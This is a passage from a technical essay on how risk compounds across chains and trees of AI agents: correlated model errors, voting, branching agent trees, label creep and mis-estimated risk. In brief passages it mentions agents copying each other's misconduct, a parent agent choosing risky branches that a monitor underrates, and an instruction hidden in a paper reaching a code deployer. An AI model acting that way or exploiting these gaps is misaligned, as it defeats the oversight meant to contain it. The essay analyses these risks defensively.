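| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the agents fail independently.

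In the same-model row, assuming independence overestimates failure in one arrangement and underestimates it in another. For a chain that needs both agents to be right, independence predicts failure on 61.9% of tasks, but the actual figure was 40.3%. When either agent's success is enough, it predicts failure on 14.6%, but the actual figure was 36.3%. The paper's warning that the error "runs against the operator" is right about backups and reviewers, but for a chain the error makes the operator too cautious.

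Changing the model lowered the dependence, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted a further fall from changing the vendor, but didn't find one. The difference between the last two odds ratios is not statistically significant, and the share of failures that both agents had in common rose from 73.6% to 79.5%. That rise is misleading because the smaller Mistral model is weaker and fails alone much more often, which lowers the share. A caller who compares pairs of components by this share can therefore pick the wrong pair. Sample code in *Modeling Approaches* uses this share as its measure of correlation.

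Some of the dependence in the table must come from the hand-off, because an agent that receives bad work is more likely to produce bad work. But the hand-off cannot explain all of it. In other tests, agents on the same model worked without seeing each other's output, and both still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The experiment in the table provides less evidence about which substitute to choose, because it included only one alternative model from each vendor, and changing the model also changed how capable the second agent was. The models were also of medium size and failed on well over a third of tasks. Dependence also appeared in a smaller test with a stronger first agent, xAI's grok-4.5. That agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all 33.

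### Errors that different models share

Larger comparisons also suggest that using two different models is weak evidence that their errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A caller who switches to two more accurate models will see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be identical.

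Identical errors matter most when the caller treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, are both wrong on 5%, and give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. (The 10% and 5% are invented.) The caller accepts a wrong answer on 3% of questions. If the models erred independently and each picked at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 0.33%. Kim and colleagues find a related problem when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

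Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer because the question has one very tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by checking how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. They scored 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks, where 0 means a pair fails together no more than chance would predict and 1 is the maximum. They measured how different the models' writing was by how little a file-compression program could reuse from one model's text when compressing the other's. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models this way could roughly halve the shared errors beyond chance, but even the most different pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Choosing models whose answers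 differed in meaning barely changed the score (0.141 against 0.139).

Majority voting can be much less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time.

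A model's confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's gpt-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It measures a model's confidence by how consistently the model answers over repeated attempts. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it consistently. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. This is only weak evidence, because there were too few shared errors for the agreement on wrong answers to be statistically significant.

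### Measuring dependence in a particular system

A caller can't rely on any of these figures for the dependence between its own two components on its own requests, but it can measure that dependence by running both on the same inputs. *Modeling Approaches* suggests sending the threats that one layer misses to the second layer and comparing the second layer's miss rate on them with its usual one. If each layer misses 10% of all threats, but the second misses 55% of those the first missed, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5% of all threats. With three layers, the third needs testing on the threats that got past the first two.

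It is difficult to collect enough failures to test the later layers. If the first layer misses 1% of threats, developers need about 10,000 threats to collect 100 misses. If the second layer then misses 10 of those 100, only 10 cases remain for testing the third. Developers with too few failures can still use a cautious value of β and check whether the design remains acceptable.

Components can be independent under some conditions and dependent under others. *Formal Definitions* gives the example of two verification systems that work independently on an ordinary day but both start taking shortcuts under heavy load. Agents that can see one another's work may also copy one another's misconduct, which tests of each agent alone would miss. A caller who relies on two checks under heavy load should therefore test them together, at that load and with the access to each other's output that they will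 have in use.

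## How inherited risk grows with depth and with the number of calls

The examples so far have mostly involved two or three components that each do one job. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a single request, calling a model, a tool or another agent at each one. Over that many calls, a failure rate that looks harmless for one call can make at least one failure almost certain.

### Chains of a fixed length

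Suppose a job takes n steps, the job fails if any step fails, and each step fails with probability p given that all earlier steps succeeded. The job succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The chance that a job fails depends mainly on n × p, the number of steps times the failure rate per step. This product is the expected number of failures if the job could carry on after each one. When n × p is well below 1, the chance of failure is about n × p. When it reaches 1, a long job fails about 63% of the time. To finish a million steps with 90% reliability, a system needs a failure rate of about one in ten million per step.

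Repeated calls to one component count as steps too. With a 5% bug rate and 20 releases a month, the Code Deployer in Gooen's research assistant has a 64% chance of shipping at least one bug in a month. The effect on expected loss depends on what happens after a bug. If every bug causes $20,000 of damage, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of releases. If the first bug ends the job, the loss can occur only once, so the expected loss levels off at $20,000 as the number of planned releases grows.

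### When later steps repair errors

Errors compound in this way only if no later step repairs them. Suppose each step spoils a correct intermediate result 1% of the time and repairs a wrong one 20% of the time. As the chain gets longer, the share of wrong results settles where new errors and repairs balance, at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 4.8%. Without repairs it would climb towards 100%. This calculation covers only the final result, so it leaves out harm done before a repair, such as the damage from a bug that was live for an hour before a later step fixed it.

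A coding agent that runs tests after every change gets many chances to repair its work. Reid and colleagues give long-range planning as an example of the opposite case, where the agent gets no feedback on whether its plan is the best one, so early errors compound with every later step.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how many errors survive a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures after the first stage. With no added checks, 60.7% survived into the final report. An automatic check against reference figures at every hand-off reduced this to 16.2%.

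Running the check only at the end left 58.4%, and Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The comparison is unfair to final checks, because their final check could flag an error but nothing could then correct it. In a separate test, a similar automatic check still recognized 67.1% of the false figures at the last stage, so a caller who sent flagged reports back would remove many of them. Early checks do have an advantage. In the same test, the check recognized 91.9% right after the first stage, before a false cost figure could become a growth rate and then a sentence about rising costs.

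Singh and Pawar also predict survival by multiplying the shares of errors that the three checks miss: 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%. But each share describes all 346 errors, not just those that got past the earlier checks. The second and third checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught, and they raised the total only from 75.4% to 76.9%. The share that escaped all three was therefore 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. (Survival was lower than that because some of these figures never reached the final report.)

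Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use measurements of each agent to predict how an error spreads. They run the same task with and without a planted error and score how much the content of each agent's input and output changes. In the simplest chain, the effects multiply. If every agent passes on 80% of the change it receives, 11% of the original change is left after ten agents. If every agent magnifies the change by 20%, a small change grows about sixfold over the same ten agents. Where a workflow splits and rejoins, the effects along all the paths add up.

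They tested the method on six kinds of workflow with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the test conditions was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. The method also picked out an agent to intervene on, and supplying that agent with retrieved evidence raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. The method's scores measure how much an error changes the output, not the probability that the final answer is wrong, so a caller can't multiply them by the damage from a wrong answer to get an expected loss.

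The spread of an error also depends on how many agents repeat it. In experiments in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error planted in the first agent's instructions moved through chain-shaped workflows one agent at a time. An agent that receives the same error from several others is more likely to adopt it, and above a certain threshold a single error can spread quickly through the whole group.

### Error amplification in teams of agents

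*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It reports that independent teams, in which three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them, amplify errors 17.2 times. The reported figure is 4.4 times for centrally coordinated teams, in which an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results.

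These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the text the agents produce while working. They don't compare failure rates. The last column below gives the ratio of failure rates, calculated from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Amplification of work | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
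| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized (agents debate) | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and debate) | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio cannot be 17.2, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks and no team can fail on more than 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the 17.2 next to a proof that n independent agents can multiply the probability of failure by at most n. That limit is 3 for three agents, so the two numbers must measure different things.

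The amplification of work also had no statistically significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination. They attribute the differences between arrangements mainly to efficiency and overhead. Orchestrators and debates caught mistakes, reducing factual errors by 22.7% on average, but they also introduced failures that a single agent can't have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

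The type of task mattered more than the type of team. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and markets in parallel, central coordination raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, it lowered the rate from 57% to 28%. In one example, the orchestrator assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting needed an agent. Whether independent teams do worse than a single agent may also depend on the model. In a later test on web research, they did worse with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%).

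The number of calls also grows faster than the number of agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and a curve fitted to the team averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If each turn had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of making the task fail, the risk would rise from 0.7% for the single agent to 15% for the team of ten. The curve is fitted to only a few averages, so the figures for larger teams are rough.

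### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. If the model made a mistake once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate they measured, the chance of finishing without an error would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

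The system used fresh calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call received only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one led every other by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Their formula for the effect of voting follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is wrong with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is less likely by a factor of (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. Because every winning sequence has such a counterpart,

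P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

and a chain of n steps, each decided by vote, succeeds with probability

[1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ]⁻ⁿ

| Error rate per vote | Lead required | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 votes | 35% |
| 0.1% | 3 votes | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 votes | 34% |
| 1% | 4 votes | 98.9% |

At an error rate of 0.1%, raising the required lead by one vote lets the system complete about 1,000 times as many steps with the same reliability, so the lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For n steps, a required lead of k and an error rate of p, the total number of votes is about n × k / (1 − 2p), or a little over three million here. Voting cuts the failure rate per step to about one in a billion, but errors still compound, and the chance of success would fall below 95% after roughly 50 million steps.

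Splitting the task finely keeps the cost of voting low. If each call handled many moves, two answers would match only if all their moves matched. At a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much for the same reliability.

The formula assumes that votes on the same step are independent and that every step has the same error rate. The second assumption is more likely to fail. Repeated answers from one model to the same prompt are separate random draws, but some prompts mislead the model far more often than others. If the model favored one wrong answer 60% of the time on a single step, a lead of three votes would pick the right answer only 23% of the time, and the whole job could succeed no more often than that. More votes would lower that chance further, because voting makes the more common answer more likely to win.

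Meyerson and colleagues found signs that some steps were harder than others. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run, but this happened much more often. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which tended to come from muddled reasoning, reduced these double errors. One move still needed 18 votes before the right answer won, and some of the wrong answers came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end.

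The result is strong evidence about carrying out a known procedure. The prompt supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the system could compare answers by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues mostly leave the harder case, in which the model must work out the steps itself, to future work. In the research assistant, the Code Deployer could take a vote on a one-line change, but two correct summaries of the same paper will rarely match word for word. The system would need another component to judge whether the summaries agree, and that component can also be wrong.

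### Components that create components

So far the number of steps has been fixed, but some agents create others while they work, and those may create more. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) examines how much risk such a system accumulates. Most of the new agents only explore. A coding agent might start ten assistants in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software with no network access, and have each draft a fix. If outside controls make a given harm impossible from inside the sandbox, these assistants don't add to the risk of that harm. The risk grows when an assistant receives authority to do something irreversible, such as deploying its fix.

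Wang separates the tree of all agents from the smaller tree of agents with authority. Each authorized agent creates m sandboxed candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s, so the mean number of authorized children per authorized agent is R = m × s. An agent could create ten candidates and still have an R of 0.5 if only one in 20 received authority. *From Spark to Fire* also has a threshold at R = 1, but its R describes how an error spreads through messages.

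Suppose each authorized agent causes the harm with probability p, independently of all the others, and let x be the probability that harm occurs anywhere in the tree. The tree is harmless only if the first agent does no harm and neither do any of its authorized children or their descendants. If the first agent has K authorized children,

1 − x = (1 − p) × average of (1 − x)ᴷ

When x is small, the average is about 1 − Rx + (β/2)x², where β is the average of K × (K − 1) and reflects how often an agent has several authorized children. Substituting this and dropping the smallest terms gives

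p ≈ (1 − R)x + (β/2)x²

The size of R determines which term dominates:

- **R below 1.** The first term dominates, so x ≈ p / (1 − R). The tree contains 1 / (1 − R) authorized agents on average, and each adds about p.
- **R equal to 1.** The first term vanishes, so x ≈ √(2p/β). The total risk falls only with the square root of p.
- **R above 1.** The approximation fails because x stays large even when p is tiny. There is a fixed chance that the tree of authorized agents never stops growing. If it doesn't stop, there are infinitely many opportunities for harm, and harm is certain. The total risk can't fall below that chance.

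The table uses a Poisson distribution for the number of authorized children, so β = R². The Poisson is the standard choice when there are many candidates and each has a small chance of promotion.

| Authorized children per agent (R) | Total risk at p = 0.001 | Total risk at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1 | about 4.5% | about 0.45% |
| 1.5 | about 58% | about 58% |

Making every agent a hundred times safer cuts the total risk a hundredfold in the first row and tenfold in the second, and has almost no effect in the third. When R is 1.5, promoting fewer candidates reduces the total risk far more than making each agent safer.

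A limit on depth removes the floor on total risk, because a finite tree has only finitely many chances of harm. But if R is above 1, the limit has to be tight to keep the risk low. Applying Wang's equation one generation at a time, with R = 1.5 and p = 0.001, gives a total risk of 2% if the tree stops five generations below the first agent, 14% after ten and 56% after 20. With the limit at ten generations, reducing p to 0.00001 lowers the total to about 0.17%.

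Dependence between agents can bring back a floor on total risk even when R is below 1. In Wang's example, a shared defect causes the harm whenever it is present. If the chance of such a defect is 1%, the total risk at R = 0.5 is about 1.2% instead of 0.2%, and lowering p can't reduce it below 1%.

Wang's numerical results come from solving this equation and from a simulation of choosing among candidates, not from running AI agents. Nobody has shown that real agent trees follow the model, which assumes every authorized agent behaves alike. A hard task may lead an agent both to create more assistants and to promote more of them. Wang recommends using the model as a diagnostic. A developer can estimate R from a system's logs by counting how many authorized agents each authorized agent creates. An average close to or above 1 would be a reason to restrict promotion or to adopt Wang's budget for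 total harm, which doesn't require the agents to be independent.

### Why developers may create too many hand-offs

In Meyerson's puzzle, each call received everything it needed in a few lines, so a hand-off lost nothing. In most work, a hand-off loses some context and makes it harder to establish who caused a mistake, and the developer who adds it may not bear either consequence. The puzzle therefore doesn't show that developers should always split work as finely as possible.

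In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino models delegation as a game in which a regulator decides what share of hand-off costs developers must bear, and the developers then choose where to divide a sequence of tasks. Hoshino proves that if developers bear less than the full cost, they divide the work into more steps than is best for society.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first hand-off saves a developer $10, the second $5, the third $3.33 and so on, with the nth saving $10/n. If each hand-off costs $2 in lost context and extra auditing, the developer should stop at five. A developer who bears only half of that cost has an incentive to continue to ten.

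In Hoshino's model, the loss to society from over-dividing a workflow doesn't depend on the workflow's length or the agents' productivity. Making developers bear the full cost of failed hand-offs would remove the loss, but enforcement is expensive, so the best share for them to bear balances the reduction in loss against the cost of enforcement. The remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. These are theorems about an idealized workflow that a developer can divide as finely as they like. How far real developers over-divide depends on how much of the cost of a failed hand-off they pay.

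## When inherited risk is overestimated

A cautious estimate of a caller's risk may count every fault in every component below it, and the total can be many times too high. Ignoring masking inflates the estimate, and so does assuming that the steps of a chain fail independently when they tend to fail together. The rest of this section covers other causes, some of them much larger.

### Faults that no call reaches

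A caller can include a faulty component and never run the faulty part. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from software libraries. Maven is a public store of Java packages, most of which depend on other packages that have dependencies of their own. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined about three million Maven package versions released between September 2021 and September 2022. They compared two tests of whether a known security flaw affects a package.

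The first test counts a package as affected if any of its direct or indirect dependencies contains a flaw. By that test, 40% of the versions, more than a million, were affected. The second test builds a call graph of the package and its dependencies and looks for a path from any of the package's own functions to a flawed one. Fewer than 1% of the versions, about 14,000, had such a path, so the first test overstated the number roughly 80-fold. In terms of the four-part product, using the first test amounts to setting the call probability to 1 for every flaw.

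Later studies also find large overestimates, though smaller ones. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation-Based Vulnerability Impact Assessment for Software Supply Chains*, traced 100 flaws through the whole Maven store. Checking which packages import and call the flawed code ruled out 94.9% of the versions that depended on a flawed release, directly or through other packages. Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, did the same for 27 flaws in npm, the main store of JavaScript packages. They found that 68% of the packages flagged by dependency could not reach the flaw, a threefold overestimate.

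The share of dependents that call a flawed function varies greatly by library. Lodash is a collection of hundreds of small utility functions. Of the 396,112 versions that directly depend on a release with one particular flaw, only 2.9% call the flawed function. The debug library does one job, and more than 70% of its direct dependents call its flawed function. A caller can therefore discount the risk of a broad component that it barely uses, but can hardly discount the risk of a narrow one. Pu and colleagues add that a reachable flaw may still be harmless, because an attacker also has to get the right input to it.

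These studies rely on call graphs that a tool builds from the code without running it, and such a tool can miss calls. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, checked one such tool by running two Python programs. In the first, the tool's call graph showed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran. In the second, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Most of the missing calls went through values, such as a function that one part of the program passes to another, or through Python features that run code without a visible call. Adding four missing links to the first program's call graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

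They chose programs on which the tool disagreed with a call graph made by hand, so the error rates are probably not typical of Python. Mir and colleagues also set up their Java analysis to err towards including paths that may not exist. The npm figure is less certain because the tool behind it resolved only 274 of 421 calls between packages in a test, so some of the packages in the 68% may reach the flaw after all.

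An agent that chooses its tools as it works has no fixed call graph to search, so even a tool it has never used remains reachable until the agent's developers remove it.

### The same failure counted twice

Suppose the Summarizer in Gooen's research assistant and a new fact-checker both use one search tool, which is down for 2% of requests. Each inherits a 2% risk. A single outage stops both, so their caller also inherits a 2% risk, but adding the two risks would give 4%. If the tool instead failed independently on each query, the chance that at least one of the two queries failed would be 3.96%, close to the sum.

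Fault-tree analysis deals with shared parts through minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the harm. It is minimal if the harm would not follow from any smaller part of the group. Let S be an outage of the search tool, and let A and B be the Summarizer's and the fact-checker's own failures, each with probability 1%. If the job fails when either component fails, the condition is

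(A or S) or (B or S) = A or B or S

The minimal cut sets are A, B and S, each on its own, and the outage appears once. If the job fails only when both components fail, the condition is

(A or S) and (B or S) = S or (A and B)

and the minimal cut sets are S alone, and A together with B. The table assumes that A, B and S are independent.

| The job fails if | Treating the two branches as separate | Using minimal cut sets |
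|---|---|---|
| Either component fails | 6% (adding 3% and 3%) | 3.95% |
| Both components fail | 0.09% (multiplying 2.98% by 2.98%) | 2.01% |

In the second row, the double counting understates the risk by a factor of more than 20. A caller should therefore look for shared parts before concluding that a simple calculation overestimates the risk.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* that fault trees and similar methods from hardware safety do not suit AI systems, and it is hard to list the ways a language model can fail or to put a stable probability on each. Removing a duplicate is still valid for any system that the tree describes correctly, because it is a matter of logic.

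Adding probabilities overshoots even when the components share nothing, and the error grows with the size of the risks.

| Risk of each of ten components | Sum | Chance that at least one fails, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |

The probabilities of the six harm modes in the Delegation Risk Framework's research assistant add up to 8.6%, but the chance of at least one occurring is 8.4% if they are independent. The $1,770 total expected loss is not overestimated in this way, because expected losses add exactly unless a loss can happen only once. For example, if ten independent components each have a 10% chance of losing the same $100,000 contract, their expected losses add up to $100,000, but the company expects to lose about $65,000.

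A caller can often replace the sum of its components' risks with a better estimate by measuring how often each component works when the earlier ones have worked. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of safety checks for an agent such as a care robot, covering its plan, its surroundings and its movements. As an invented example, suppose each layer holds 90% of the time. From those rates alone, the caller can conclude only that all three hold at least 70% of the time. If tests show that the second holds in 97% of the cases where the first does, and the third in 98% of the cases where both do, then all three hold 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 86% of the time, and the risk estimate falls from 30% to 14%.

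### Labels that only go up

Information-flow control is a security method that labels data, for example as "confidential" or "untrusted", and restricts what a program may do with it based on the label. A component's output takes the strictest label among its inputs, which is the worst-class rule applied to data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies the resulting problem of label creep, in which labels accumulate until the rules block harmless work.

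Suppose the research assistant has a rule against deploying code on the basis of untrusted text. The Summarizer reads a paper from the open web, and the Coordinator reads the summary at step 5 of a 20-step session. Because the Coordinator remembers what it has read, all 16 steps from step 5 on are labeled untrusted, even if only two of them use the summary. The Code Deployer would then refuse to deploy a typo fix that the human requested at the start.

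Ordinary programs can reduce label creep by tracking exactly which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can do that precisely for a language model. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) can label each field of a tool's result separately, but once the data pass through the model, the system treats all of the data as a possible influence on the answer.

Gregory and colleagues simulated tasks of 20 tool calls shared among five agents with memory, and measured how the agents' layout affected the share of calls labeled high-sensitivity. With four sensitive calls per task, the share was about five percentage points higher in a star layout, where a central agent relays every message, than in an ideal layout, where agents that need each other's results talk directly. In a ring, it was about three points higher than the ideal. Using more agents or giving the sensitive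 tools to only a few of them reduced the spread of the label, but more agents mean more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and 20 have 190.

Even the ideal layout didn't prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their measure probably overstates the harm, because it counts every labeled call as lost, while a real policy would block only some of them. The simulation included no language models.

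Recent agent designs try to keep labels from spreading or to allow exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two systems that hide untrusted data from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on anything a tool returns. In FIDES, the planner may look at the hidden data, but it then takes on the data's label and loses some of its freedom to act. *SafeFlow* (2026) releases some suspended actions if the task requires them and their target is authorized, but it doesn't clear a label based on a model's own explanation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much an output reveals about its sources, and looser restrictions for documents that a known maintainer has signed.

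Each exception also creates a vulnerability. If the assistant can remove the "untrusted" label from a summary too easily, an instruction hidden in a paper could again reach the Code Deployer.

### Margins on top of margins

The Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections* advises a bias towards overestimating risk. That is sensible for a single estimate, but the margins multiply when every level adds its own. If a tool's developer, the agent's developer, the team, the department and the company each double the estimate, the final figure is 2⁵ = 32 times the original. The Code Deployer's $1,100 a month becomes $35,200, far above the example's budget of $2,000. Even margins of 20% at each level would multiply the estimate by about 2.5.

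The components at the bottom are overestimated the most. A tool that the company calls directly, with a true expected loss of $500, would appear as $1,000 after one doubling. A tool five levels down, with a true expected loss of $100, would appear as $3,200 after five doublings, so the company would spend its effort on the less risky tool.

One remedy is for each level to pass up its best estimate and, separately, its uncertainty, so that the top level can add a single margin. Suppose a factor of two at each level covers the true figure with a certain confidence, and the errors are independent and lognormal. The uncertainty in the logarithm then grows with the square root of the number of levels, so a margin of 2^√5, or about 4.7, gives the same confidence for a chain of five levels. If every level tends to be too optimistic for the same reason, the errors are not independent, and the right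 margin could be much closer to 2^5, or 32.

### Charging before a branch can act

A developer who limits the total probability of a harm can treat the limit as a budget and deduct each new agent's risk from it. Wang compares two rules for when to deduct the risk of agents that start in a sandbox. One rule deducts it when the system creates a branch (a new agent and its work) and never adds it back. The other deducts it when a branch is activated, meaning it receives authority to do something irreversible.

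Wang proves that charging at activation allows every policy that charging at creation allows, with the same actions and the same chance of harm. The system creates every branch that acts, and no charge is negative, so the charges for the branches that act can't exceed the charges for all the branches created, and a policy that stays within the budget when charged at creation also does so when charged at activation. The best policy under charging at activation is therefore at least as good as the best under charging at creation.

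Counting a branch's risk against the budget when the branch is activated, rather than when it is created, sometimes gives better results. In a simulation, each branch drafts a candidate solution, and the parent activates the one with the highest score, which is an imperfect measure of quality. The risk budget is 5% and each branch counts for 1%, so counting at creation allows at most five candidates. Counting at activation uses 1% however many candidates there are, and the best number turned out to be 14. The average value of the result, after subtracting a penalty for the extra computing, rose from 0.697 to 0.737, or 5.75%. Counting at creation would have used 14% for those 14 candidates, although only the activated one could do any harm.

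The proof assumes that the sandbox prevents the harm and that each charge still covers a branch's risk after the parent has chosen that branch. Suppose half of all branches are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 1%, but a charge of 1% is too low if the parent mostly promotes branches from the risky half, perhaps because harder problems need real access.

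### The case for erring high

Mir and colleagues argue that in security work a missed fault can do more harm than a false alarm, because someone who wrongly believes a function is safe may suffer an attack, while an expert can review a false alarm and dismiss it. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the costs and on how many alarms are real. If checking an alarm costs $200 and ignoring a real one costs $20,000 on average, checking saves money whenever more than 1% of alarms are real. At the 5% that remained in Ruan and colleagues' study, the caller should check every alarm. At Mir and colleagues' 1.2%, checking would barely save money, and it might not save any if many of the reachable flaws cannot be exploited.

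This calculation assumes that somebody has time to check every alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are real, but a team can check only 50 and has no way to rank them. It will find two or three real ones on average. A filter that removed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones would leave 145, and the team would find about 17 real ones by checking 50 of those. Pu and colleagues' tool did at least this well on a small test of 12 applications, keeping all 21 real alarms that a standard checker had raised and reducing the false ones from 32 to two.

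Pu and colleagues blame false alarms for "patching paralysis". They cite industry figures that 80% of the outside packages in companies' applications go more than a year without an update, although fixes exist for over 95% of the vulnerable ones. These figures don't show that false alarms are the cause, since companies may also delay updates because they take work and can break things. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Common Mistakes* lists other drawbacks of protecting a low-risk system as if it were high-risk, including slower development, resentment among staff and fewer resources for the systems that need them.

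Overestimates do more damage when they inflate some risks more than others, because the caller may then deal with them in the wrong order. In the Maven data, judged by dependency, a flaw in the networking library netty-codec-http seemed to affect 142,177 package versions, and one in dom4j, which handles XML files, seemed to affect 47,820. But only 90 versions could reach the netty-codec-http flaw, while 1,438 could reach the dom4j flaw. A team that worked down the list by apparent size would have started with the flaw that mattered less.

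A caller can also record some risks as unknown instead of choosing a high or low figure. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried this with a rule that changes "unreachable" to "unknown" when the call graph around a function looks incomplete. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in the first program and 15 of the 19 in the second. But the tool had also dismissed five security warnings in the first program, all in functions that ran, and the rule corrected none of those dismissals.

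## When inherited risk is underestimated

A caller can underestimate inherited risk by using a failure rate measured on inputs unlike its own, or by relying on redundant checks that share a model and miss the same errors. Even a caller that avoids both mistakes can get a figure that is too low, because components can become more dangerous when they work together, and tests of each one alone don't reveal this.

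### Selection by the caller

The average risk across all branches underestimates the inherited risk if the parent agent gives authority mostly to the risky ones. In Wang's general example, half the branches are harmless and the others each cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart reports r for every branch, which is right on average. If the parent uses a signal to pick out the dangerous half and gives authority only to those branches, every branch it authorizes has a risk of 2r, while the monitor still reports r.

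Wang points out that a recursive system can repeat the filtering at every level. Suppose, as an invented example, that one branch in eight has an 8% chance of harm and the rest have none, so the average risk is 1%. Each of three levels passes on half of the branches it receives, always including the dangerous ones. The average risk rises to 2%, then 4%, then 8%. If the system has a risk budget of 5% and still charges 1% per branch, it could approve five of the remaining branches. If they failed independently, the chance of at least one harm would be 34%.

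A caller can make a similar mistake when choosing a safe component. Suppose ten components all fail on 5% of tasks, and the caller tests each on 100 tasks and picks the one with the fewest failures. On average, the winner will have failed about twice, so the caller would record a failure rate of about 2% instead of 5%. A second test of the winner on fresh tasks removes the bias.

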